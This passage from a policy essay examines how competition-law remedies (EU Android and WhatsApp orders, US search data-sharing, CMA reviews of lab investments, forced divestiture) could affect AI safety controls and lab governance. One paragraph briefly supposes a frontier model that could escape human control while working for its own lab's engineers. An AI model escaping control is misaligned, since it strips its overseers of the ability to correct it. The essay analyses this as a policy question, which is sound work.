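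An access remedy could also weaken controls if it prevents staged releases. Suppose a lab plans to give a new model to 50 vetted customers for six weeks and then to everyone. Requiring it to supply all competitors from the first day would prevent the trial. If the lab instead had to choose the 50 by published criteria, it could still run the trial but would find it harder to reserve early access for favored partners.

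The European Commission's July 2026 decision on Android imposes a modest duty to supply models. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on AI services, Google must let other companies' AI services use the small models preinstalled on Android phones, including Gemini Nano, on equal terms with its own services. The duty covers only models that Google already makes accessible to outsiders, so Google can still decide which models to release.

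Portability raises hardly any safety problems, because a user who moves conversations and saved instructions to another assistant does not take the model with them. The new provider may not know that the old one had flagged the user for misuse, but that is true of anyone who opens a second account.

Opening access to cloud computing is a little harder to reconcile with safety. A cloud company can notice when an unknown customer starts training a very large model, and a duty to serve everyone could remove that safeguard. An authority could require fair terms and still let cloud companies check customers' identities, as long as they treat a start-up and their own AI partner alike. Easier switching also lets a customer turned away by one cloud company try another, so these checks would work better if safety law required them of all cloud companies. A lab that moves to a second cloud also has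 to protect its weights in more places.

Support for open-weight models can conflict most directly with safety, because developers cannot recall the weights once they are released. The CMA and the FTC both knew that criminals use open models and still saw them as good for competition, which is a sensible position for most models. But some support, such as free use of French public supercomputers, depends on publication. That is a good rule for a model like CroissantLLM, but a simple exception would let researchers keep the weights private, without paying for computing time, if a test found a dangerous ability.

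### "Closely scrutinized"

Competition officials expected companies to cite security as a reason for not opening their systems to others. On 23 July 2024, in *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*, Vestager, Cardell and colleagues (2024) set out principles of fair dealing, interoperability and choice on behalf of the European Commission, the CMA, the US Justice Department and the FTC. On interoperability, they wrote that competition and innovation would probably be greater the more AI products, services and inputs work with one another, and that any claims "that interoperability requires sacrifices to privacy and security will be closely scrutinized".

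The authorities promised only to examine such claims, not to reject them, so a company with good evidence has little reason to worry. But Vestager and colleagues did not promise to examine a competitor's claim that opening a product would be harmless as closely, and they did not say who would have to prove what.

The officials also wrote about privacy and security rather than catastrophic harm, and their statement does not mention dangerous models. The consumer risks it lists are deceptive practices, misuse of people's data, and failure to tell people when they are dealing with AI. It therefore does not cover a lab that withholds a model because it could help someone build a weapon. The authorities might still view such a lab with the suspicion they formed in disputes over phones and app stores.

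The statement did not bind any of the four agencies, each of which kept its "sovereign and independent" power to decide. Three of the four signatories had left office by early 2025, so the statement is a better guide to what the agencies thought in 2024 than to what they would do now.

### Who has to prove that openness is dangerous?

Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper to let other companies' products work with the features of its operating system, free of charge. But the gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect the integrity of the operating system, virtual assistant, hardware or software features, if they are "duly justified by the gatekeeper" (quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026)).

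The company that wants to restrict access therefore bears the burden of proof. If a competing assistant could read passwords from a phone's screen, Google might be able to justify hiding the password fields, but it would need much better evidence to justify hiding the whole screen.

The Commission read this exception narrowly in an earlier decision about Apple and devices that connect to iPhones. It held that lawmakers had considered cyber security and data protection as separate justifications and had rejected them, accepting only integrity. Apple could not exclude a company just because it did not trust that company, since nobody else can verify whether a gatekeeper trusts a company.

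In the Android decision, the Commission was more cautious. Google has to open 11 features that AI assistants need, but may limit five of them to assistants that meet standards for privacy, security and integrity:

- operating other apps on the user's behalf by imitating taps and typing
- carrying out tasks that other apps make available, such as sending a message
- changing the phone's settings
- searching the data that apps store on the phone
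- making suggestions based on what the user is doing.

A faulty or hijacked assistant could also do the most damage through these features. For example, if an assistant can order groceries in another app, a criminal who hijacks it could use it to place orders.

Google must publish draft terms for certifying assistants by 1 February 2027 and accept applications from 1 May. It has to justify its conditions, and each competitor that applies has to prove that it meets them. Applicants should get a decision within four weeks. Google can still temporarily suspend a certified assistant if Google has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause immediate harm to users.

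Wolters Kluwer criticises this arrangement for giving Google back some of the discretion that the Commission had denied Apple. The five features are among the most valuable to a competing assistant. Conditions such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" are difficult to test. Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke certificates, and chooses the body that hears appeals.

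The objection to Google's control over certifiers and appeals is convincing because Google's assistant, Gemini, competes with the applicants. The case against certification itself is weaker, because an agent that controls other apps is more dangerous than a pair of headphones, and it is reasonable to ask more of its developer. The Commission could keep the security checks and remove most of the conflict of interest by having a public body approve the certifiers and hear appeals.

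According to TechCentral.ie's *EU forces Google to open up Android and its search engine*, Google warned that the Commission's July decisions could undermine users' privacy, safety and security. Google has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but the Commission evidently accepted part of the argument, since it allowed certification.

The exception protects phones better than it protects the public. An assistant that runs properly on Android but helps its owner plan a cyberattack does not compromise the integrity of the operating system. The Commission also relies on user consent as a safeguard, but that does not help when the user is the attacker. Preventing such misuse falls under the AI Act and is also the responsibility of the assistant's developer. Interoperability does not stop the developer from preventing it when the model runs on the developer's servers. The decision also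 lets outside companies install models that run entirely on the phone. These are harder to monitor, but they have to be small enough for a phone to run.

### WhatsApp and the rival assistants

The Commission's order against Meta concerns WhatsApp, a messaging service that assistants use to reach customers. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, explained that until January 2026 WhatsApp users could chat with assistants such as ChatGPT, Perplexity, Luzia and Poke. The companies behind them used the same interface as airlines, shops and other businesses.

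The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) reports that on 15 October 2025 Meta introduced a policy banning other companies' general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's interface, leaving only Meta AI. In March 2026 Meta let them return for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to a ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms within five working days and keep it open until the investigation ends. Meta can be fined up to 10 per cent of its yearly turnover if it doesn't comply.

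Because these are interim measures, the Commission had to show only an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition, rather than prove that Meta broke the law. It has very rarely used this power. Ribera, who is responsible for competition policy, argued that in a fast-moving market competition can be lost long before a final decision.

The Commission's announcement does not mention any security argument from Meta. Meta's public objection was about money. According to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*, Meta called the order a "regulatory overreach subsidised by the many European companies that pay" and said it would appeal.

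The order does little to weaken controls on dangerous models. Whether a question arrives through WhatsApp or ChatGPT's own app, OpenAI's model still runs on servers that OpenAI uses, so the company can monitor conversations and withdraw the model. Meta presumably also keeps the old terms' rules against spam and fraud. The main safety risk is that an assistant with poor safeguards can reach more people. If that had been Meta's concern, it could have set a safety standard for every assistant, including Meta AI, and excluded only those that failed.

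The Commission stressed that Meta had built the interface for other companies and had previously let assistants use it. That history makes Meta's conduct look more like exclusion than caution. Meta has not publicly described any new danger from the assistants that arose on 15 October 2025.

### Security conditions on Google's search data

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. He set out the remedies in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which he signed on 5 December. He declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share parts of its web index and some data about users' searches with qualified competitors, which can include companies that offer AI chatbots.

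The European Commission imposed a similar duty under Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act, in a decision it adopted on the same day as the one on Android. Its *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on search data describes the duty.

| | US court order | European Commission decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who can qualify | Companies with a plan to compete in or with search or search advertising | Search services, including chatbots with search, that meet tests of size and experience or funding |
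| Permitted use | Serving users through a search engine, search ads or an AI product | Improving search services, but not training general-purpose AI models |
| Excluded on security grounds | Companies that pose a risk to US national security | Sanctioned companies, those under the control of a high-risk country, and others by special decision |
| Checks | Regular security and privacy audits, with yearly recertification | An independent audit before access, another within six months, then yearly |
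| Price | Marginal cost | Extra cost of sharing plus a reasonable return |

Both orders deal mainly with privacy, because search queries can reveal illnesses, debts and home addresses. In Europe, Google must remove account names, exact times and rare search terms, and place each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. In the United States, the plaintiffs, the Justice Department and the states, choose the safeguards with advice from a committee of technical experts.

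Search data can help a chatbot find current information, but it does not give anyone access to another company's model. The American order expressly exempts Google from disclosing its algorithms, its ranking signals and "post-trained LLMs", meaning language models that have been through the later stages of training. The Commission likewise excludes Google's algorithms and technology from the duty to share search data.

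Overcautious safeguards can make an access remedy useless. According to the Commission, Google's first version of the European data removed between 90 and 100 per cent of unique queries, and AI chatbots were not eligible to apply for it. The data had no meaningful uptake. Deleting all the data would protect users' privacy perfectly but leave competitors with nothing, so officials have to consider how a safeguard affects competitors as well as what it prevents.

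The argument over recertification is the part of the American case most useful for thinking about dangerous models. Google wanted competitors to prove every year that they still qualified. The plaintiffs called this "unnecessary red tape" and preferred audits when there were grounds for suspicion. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Mehta sided with Google. He reasoned that a company may already have misused the data by the time anyone has a reason to start an audit.

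That reasoning applies even more strongly to a model with dangerous abilities, where one misuse could be enough. But the judge expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to have no trouble with the yearly check. New companies, which an access remedy should help most, have more to prove.

The American order is better designed than the Android decision in one respect, because the plaintiffs, not Google, decide who qualifies. They must first consult the technical committee, which KGI's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) describes as an independent body of experts. A similar committee could judge whether a company is secure enough to use a restricted model, though it would need experts in weapons and cyberattacks as well as search engines.

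These safeguards have had little testing in practice. Both sides have appealed in the United States. Google asked to suspend the data sharing during the appeals, partly because of users' privacy (MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*). Judge Mehta refused in May 2026 because the sharing was still months away and nobody could yet point to a concrete harm. Google can ask again, and the Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access (MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). The two sides asked the appeals court for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). In Europe, Google must start sharing data in January 2027.

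### A model for eight partners

Suppose a lab's strongest model is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. The lab gives access to eight partners: five makers of widely used programs, two cloud companies that own shares in the lab, and a security company that resells the lab's products. A competing security company offers to accept the same conditions, but the lab refuses, saying the model is too dangerous to share more widely. These details are invented, but Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which the French authority described without assessing, also limited access to a consortium.

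The lab may have a good reason to keep the group small. If each company with access has a 0.5 per cent chance of letting a criminal in, the chance that at least one does is about 4 per cent with eight partners and 26 per cent with 60. So refusing a trustworthy competitor does not by itself prove that the lab wants to exclude it. But the risk would still be 4 per cent if an equally secure competitor replaced the reseller, so the lab needs another reason for choosing the reseller.

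An investigator could look for these facts:

| Fact | Suggests caution | Suggests exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Test results from before the lab chose its partners, which outsiders can check | A general warning issued after a competitor complained |
| Choice of partners | Published criteria, such as responsibility for widely used software | Investors and resellers, however good their security |
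| Treatment of competitors | The same criteria and the same waiting list | Refusal of any company that competes with the lab or its partners |
| The lab's own products | The lab also keeps the dangerous ability out of what it sells | The lab sells a security service based on the model |
| Extent of the restriction | Only the dangerous ability | Harmless uses too, although the lab could separate them |
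| Duration | A review date, or a condition for wider access | No end in sight |
| Earlier access | The lab has never offered the model widely | Competitors lose access when the lab launches a rival product |

The lab's test results would only partly settle the question, because a model can be dangerous and the lab can still use the danger as a reason to favour companies close to it. How the lab treated an equally secure competitor is better evidence, as are internal messages about why it turned that competitor down. The presence of the two investors is ambiguous, since a lab with no commercial motive might also have chosen large cloud companies, which run software that millions of people depend on.

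Selling its own tightly monitored scanning service may be the safest way for the lab to let others benefit from the model. The arrangement looks more anticompetitive if the lab refuses to sell the service to its reseller's competitors.

### What could an authority order?

In the United States, the competing security company would probably lose if it sued over the refusal alone. Section 2 of the Sherman Act applies to monopolies and attempts to create them, and even a monopolist can usually choose its customers. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), which Judge Mehta quotes, the Supreme Court warned judges not to force a company to deal with others unless they can explain the duty and supervise it properly. Google has to share data because it broke the law in other ways. The security company would have a better chance if it had been a customer before. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Court upheld a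 verdict against a ski operator that had abandoned a long-standing joint ticket with a smaller competitor.

European law is somewhat more open to such claims if the lab is dominant. Under *Bronner* (1998), a refusal to supply is generally an abuse only if the competitor cannot do without the input, the refusal would eliminate competition, and there is no objective justification. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the Court of Justice made claims easier where a dominant company has built a platform for others to use. The company can still refuse access if it shows that access would compromise the platform's security. A claim against a lab that has never offered its model to outside businesses would probably have to meet the stricter *Bronner* test. The complainant might also struggle to prove dominance while several frontier labs keep overtaking one another, unless only one lab had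 a model with the ability in question.

A lab that chooses its own customers acts alone, but if it agrees with a partner, such as a reseller, to deny access to the partner's competitor, authorities can examine the agreement under Section 1 of the Sherman Act or Article 101 TFEU.

If the authority found unfair treatment, it could order a remedy short of a general release. It could make the lab publish its criteria and apply them equally, with an outside body checking applicants' security. It could also make the lab scan the competitor's software and report any flaws privately. That would protect the competitor's own systems without giving it access to the model, though it would not help the competitor sell scanning to others.

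Authorities should be especially careful with interim measures. The Commission acted quickly on WhatsApp because competition may never return once it is lost. Giving access to a dangerous model could also do irreparable harm, since cutting off a customer later would not undo an attack. A quick order to preserve documents or keep supplying an older, safer model would carry much less risk than an order to open the strongest model within five working days.

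### Models that nobody outside can use

A lab can avoid accusations of favouring its partners by keeping a model entirely to itself. If it shelves a model on safety grounds, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, it could still use that model for its own research.

Keeping an invention for one's own use is normally lawful. A carmaker, for example, does not have to sell its best robots to other carmakers. But a frontier model can help build the next model, so a lab that keeps it to itself may pull further ahead of competitors who can buy only the older one. Because the lab gets faster research in return for the sales it gives up, lost revenue is weak evidence that it withheld the model out of caution.

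Comparing the danger a lab cites with the restriction it imposes helps show whether its safety concern is sincere. Keeping a model internal makes sense if the lab fears that criminals would misuse it, provided the weights are secure. But if the lab fears that the model will escape human control, keeping customers away solves only part of the problem, because the model could do harm while working for the lab's own engineers. A lab that cited loss of control but let the model run thousands of experiments with little supervision would have a poor safety case. A lab that also restricted its own use would give up some of the advantage of exclusive access, which is much better evidence of sincerity.

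Ordering the lab to sell such a model would be reckless if the danger is real. But an authority that counts only the models on sale may misjudge how contestable the market is. Eight labs with similar public models would look like close competitors, even if one used a far stronger model internally for its research. Labs could report in confidence to a public body what their internal models can do and how they use them. Competition officials would learn more about the gap between labs, and safety officials would learn more about the danger, without anyone else getting access to the model.

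## Could unwinding partnerships and mergers weaken safety arrangements?

Unlike access remedies, structural remedies change a lab's owners or suppliers, for instance by blocking a merger or making an investor sell its shares. The CMA reviewed several deals between large technology companies and AI developers and broke up none of them. The US government asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, then withdrew the request. Safety played almost no part in either country's cases, although separating a lab from its partner could affect safety considerably. The lab would escape some commercial pressure, but it might also lose funding and secure data centres that it needs.

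### What a lab gets from its partner

By April 2026 Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic was worth roughly $74 billion on paper, according to Fortune (2026). More than half of that was notes that can convert into shares, and the rest was non-voting shares. That month Google made a deal with Anthropic worth up to $40 billion, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026), and Amazon added $5 billion with an option for up to $20 billion more. Anthropic agreed to spend $100 billion on up to five gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon, and is to get another five from Google. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

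Contracts to supply computing power can affect safety even if they never mention it. Suppose a lab rents 100,000 chips from one supplier. It needs 60,000 to serve customers and uses 30,000 to train new models and 10,000 for safety research. If the supplier delivers 20,000 fewer than promised, the lab has to cut something, and it may cut safety research because that brings in no revenue. An exclusive contract would stop the lab from renting the missing chips elsewhere.

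An investor with a board seat could vote against a costly delay. FTC staff worried that an investor might use access to unreleased models to compete, but the same access could also let the investor notice that the lab had skipped a test.

### Four British reviews

The CMA can review a deal only if two businesses have come under common ownership or control. The lowest level of control is "material influence" (the ability to influence a company's policy), followed by de facto control (the ability to determine that policy) and full legal control. A move from one level to the next can count as a new merger. In addition, either the target's UK turnover must be above a threshold (£70 million in the Anthropic cases) or the two businesses must together supply at least 25 per cent of some product or service in the UK. The CMA considers whether the deal substantially lessens competition only after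 these conditions are met.

| Deal | Date of decision | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | It was a merger, but it did little harm to competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | The deal was too small in the UK |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft's influence had not become control |

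Inflection made a chatbot called Pi. Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including two of the founders, and bought a licence to its technology. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), taking over a team with the relevant know-how can be a merger even if the buyer acquires nothing else. The CMA cleared the deal because Pi had few users and its competitors hardly worried about it.

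In the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the partnership met neither test of size, so the case ended without a decision on whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, Anthropic had to notify Amazon first of any potential change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. In a takeover, Amazon could therefore bid against a buyer that Anthropic's directors had chosen for its safety record, even though Amazon had no votes.

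Google's shares in Anthropic also carried no votes, and it had no board seat, but it had a right to consult with Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) explains that this did not amount to material influence because other investors had the same or similar rights, Anthropic bought computing power from both Google and Amazon, and internal documents showed mostly technical contact between the companies.

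Microsoft had far more influence over OpenAI. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes how Microsoft could use its exclusive supply of computing power to pressure OpenAI. In early 2023 OpenAI proposed working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But Microsoft had acquired material influence in 2019, too long ago for the CMA to review, so the case depended on whether Microsoft had since gained control. The CMA decided that it had not, partly because the companies changed their contract in January 2025, during the inquiry. The change let OpenAI get some of its computing power elsewhere, though Microsoft kept a right of first refusal on new capacity.

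### Five days in November

The CMA had opened the OpenAI case because of a struggle over the lab's leadership. On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice. Two days later it announced that it had hired Altman, and it then offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. A large majority of the staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. On 21 November OpenAI announced that he would return and that new directors would largely replace the old board.

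The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events, since Altman, other executives and the staff had all pressured the board. It also thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. Whatever the board's reasons for dismissing him, the episode is a warning about safety bodies in general, because the nonprofit had full legal authority over OpenAI but could not stop the engineers from leaving for a company that had the chips they needed.

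The CMA's reasoning in the Inflection case suggests that it could have treated a move of most of OpenAI's staff to Microsoft as a merger. It would then have examined the loss of a competitor. The nonprofit would still have controlled OpenAI, but the people building the models would have answered to Microsoft's board.

Safety came up only in passing. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide its resources between research and training, safety work and commercial products. The CMA considered this as evidence of independence and made no finding about the safety work. In the Google case, the CMA used a footnote to describe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. The main text of the published decision mentions the Trust only to report that, as far as Anthropic knew, none of the trustees had worked at Google. The CMA's summary of the Inflection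 decision deals only with competition.

### The attempt to make Google sell

The US Justice Department and a group of states went further in November 2024, three months after a judge found that Google had an unlawful search monopoly. They asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments and to ban new ones in any company that controls "a search access point or an AI product", according to the law firm Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments* (2025). They argued that AI companies might become competitors in search, so Google should not be allowed to own parts of them. The clause was meant to cover Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *DOJ Proposal in Antitrust Case Aims to Undo Google-Anthropic Partnership*.

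Google replied that the proposal would discourage investment in AI and hurt American technological leadership, and it also appealed to national security. Anthropic asked to take part in the case because the ban "would have serious consequences" (MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight*). Its co-founder Tom Brown predicted "grievous harm" if Google had to cut its ties with AI start-ups (Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic*).

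Mintz quotes a February 2025 filing by an AI company, evidently Anthropic, in which Google had invested. The company argued that a forced sale would lower its market value and make it harder to compete "in the tight race at the AI frontier". It said this would give its much larger rivals more power, the opposite of what the government wanted. The quoted passages concern competition and do not mention safety research or the security of model weights, although Anthropic presents itself as a safety company and might have been expected to raise them.

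The government opposed Anthropic's request to join the case, saying that it came late and that Google could represent Anthropic's interests well enough, according to MLex's *DOJ asks US judge to block Anthropic intervention* (2025). The second claim is doubtful where safety is concerned, because an investor might want a lab to release its models sooner than the lab thinks wise.

On 7 March 2025 the government dropped the demand. According to the Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), evidence gathered for the remedies trial pointed to a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The department did not name these consequences. It was still worried that Google would use its capital to influence AI companies, so it asked for advance notice of future deals instead. It kept its demand that Google sell the Chrome browser.

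Anthropic also objected to the notice requirement, telling the court that it would probably deter Google from investing in smaller AI companies at all (Godoy, 2025, *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment*). This complaint was much weaker, because big companies routinely notify governments of mergers and still carry them out, and the deals at stake were worth billions.

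Judge Mehta later refused to order Google to sell Chrome. He called divestiture a "drastic" remedy and found that the government had not shown a close enough link between Google's unlawful conduct and its monopoly, according to the California Lawyers Association's *Antitrust and Consumer Protection*. He might have rejected a forced sale of Google's AI stakes for the same reason, since Google dominated search long before it invested in Anthropic.

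### What would Anthropic have lost?

Selling an investor's existing shares takes no money out of a lab, because the buyer pays the investor and the lab has already received the investor's money. A hurried sale can still lower the price at which the lab sells new shares in its next funding round. Suppose a lab wants to raise $5 billion. If new investors value it at $60 billion before their money goes in, it has to give them 7.7 per cent of the company. If a forced sale has pushed that value down to $40 billion, it has to give them 11.1 per cent. The existing owners give up a larger share of the company, but the lab still gets its $5 billion and can spend as much on safety as before.

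The size of the stake also affects how easily it could be sold. A 14 per cent stake, the figure Thurrott gives, would have been worth about $8.6 billion at Anthropic's March 2025 valuation. At the $965 billion valuation that Fortune gives for mid-2026, it would be worth about $135 billion, and few buyers could afford it without a large discount.

The ban on new investment was the greater threat. In March 2025 the government dismissed Anthropic's "highly speculative and generalized hope" of more money from Google, according to MLex's *Anthropic intervention bid in US DOJ's Google search case 'moot,' agency says* (2025). Thirteen months later, the two companies made the deal worth up to $40 billion, which the original ban would have prevented. Anthropic might have found the money elsewhere, but large amounts of computing capacity are harder to replace.

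The ban would probably have made AI more dangerous if Anthropic is more careful than the labs that would have taken its customers. But if the extra capacity mostly lets Anthropic train more powerful models sooner, the ban might have slowed the AI race by leaving the company with less money. The court had no evidence on which effect would be larger, and had little reason under antitrust law to ask for any.

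Separation is also more disruptive when the partnership is exclusive. If Anthropic had split from Google, it could have fallen back on Amazon. In 2023 OpenAI had only Microsoft, so it had the most to gain from independence but would also have suffered most from a sudden break. FTC staff found signs that OpenAI's earlier move to Microsoft's cloud was still unfinished after 17 months. A lab that has to move faster than that may copy its model weights to data centres it has not properly secured.

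### Who guards the mission after a sale?

Anthropic told the CMA that the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company and help keep it to its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Fortune reported that by October 2026, when Anthropic filed to go public, the Trust elected a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally put the mission first, according to Contrary Research.

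A forced sale of Google's stake would not have changed any of this, because the shares carried no votes. The danger would have come later, if Anthropic had been short of money and offered new investors the votes or board seats that Google never had.

A merger is more dangerous for the Trust. Its power comes from Anthropic's corporate documents, so a buyer that absorbed Anthropic could leave the Trust with nothing to control unless the terms of the deal preserved its role. Directors chosen by the Trust could resist such a deal, as could Anthropic's founders, who hold 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters.

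When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares in the business and the power to appoint the business's directors. Making Microsoft sell its shares would not affect that power, but splitting OpenAI into, say, a research lab and a company that runs ChatGPT would. If the foundation controlled only the lab, the other company could hold copies of the same models without the same oversight.

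### Can an authority attach safety conditions?

The Delaware and California attorneys general let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead after OpenAI agreed, among other things, that the foundation's safety committee could halt the release of a model. However, they were using their powers over charities and corporations, not competition law.

Competition authorities have less freedom. The CMA can block a merger or impose conditions to prevent a loss of competition, and it may consider benefits to customers such as lower prices, better quality and more innovation. As with agreements between rivals, greater reliability could count as better quality, but a lower risk to people who aren't customers would be hard to count as one of these benefits.

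UK ministers have more discretion because they can intervene in mergers on certain public-interest grounds, including media plurality and financial stability. AI safety is not among them, but ministers can add a ground with Parliament's approval, as they did for public health emergencies in 2020. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 also lets the government attach conditions to the purchase of an AI company if the purchase threatens national security, which could include a risk that model weights are stolen.

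American judges have broad discretion over remedies once they find a violation, but the case law the Department of Justice cited against Google makes restoring competition the central aim. A judge could soften or reject a proposed sale that would cripple a lab, but ordering Google to pay for safety research would be much harder to justify.

An authority can still protect safety by imposing conditions that competition concerns would justify anyway. The last column of the table is a judgement, since no authority has tried most of these conditions on a frontier lab.

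| Condition | Reason in competition law | Benefit for safety | Could an authority impose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End exclusive computing contracts | The lab can choose among suppliers | The partner has less power over the lab's plans | Yes |
| Make the old partner supply computing power during a transition | The lab stays competitive | The lab has time to move its weights securely | Yes |
| Approve the buyer of a stake or business | Another competitor can't buy it | Officials can turn away a buyer with poor security | Yes, if poor security would make the business less viable |
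| Limit what partners tell each other, except about attacks | The investor can't copy the lab's plans | Warnings still get through | Yes |
| Preserve a trust's power to elect directors | The lab stays independent of its investor | The trust can still protect the mission | Perhaps, if the investor buys only part of the lab |
| Require a minimum budget for safety | None | More testing and research | Probably not |

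The order of these steps also matters. If an authority ended exclusivity first, and made an investor sell its shares only after the lab had found other suppliers, the lab would gain most of the independence without having to switch suppliers in a hurry. Microsoft and OpenAI voluntarily loosened their contract in January 2025, on the same day that OpenAI announced Stargate, a joint venture that planned to start with $100 billion of new computing infrastructure.
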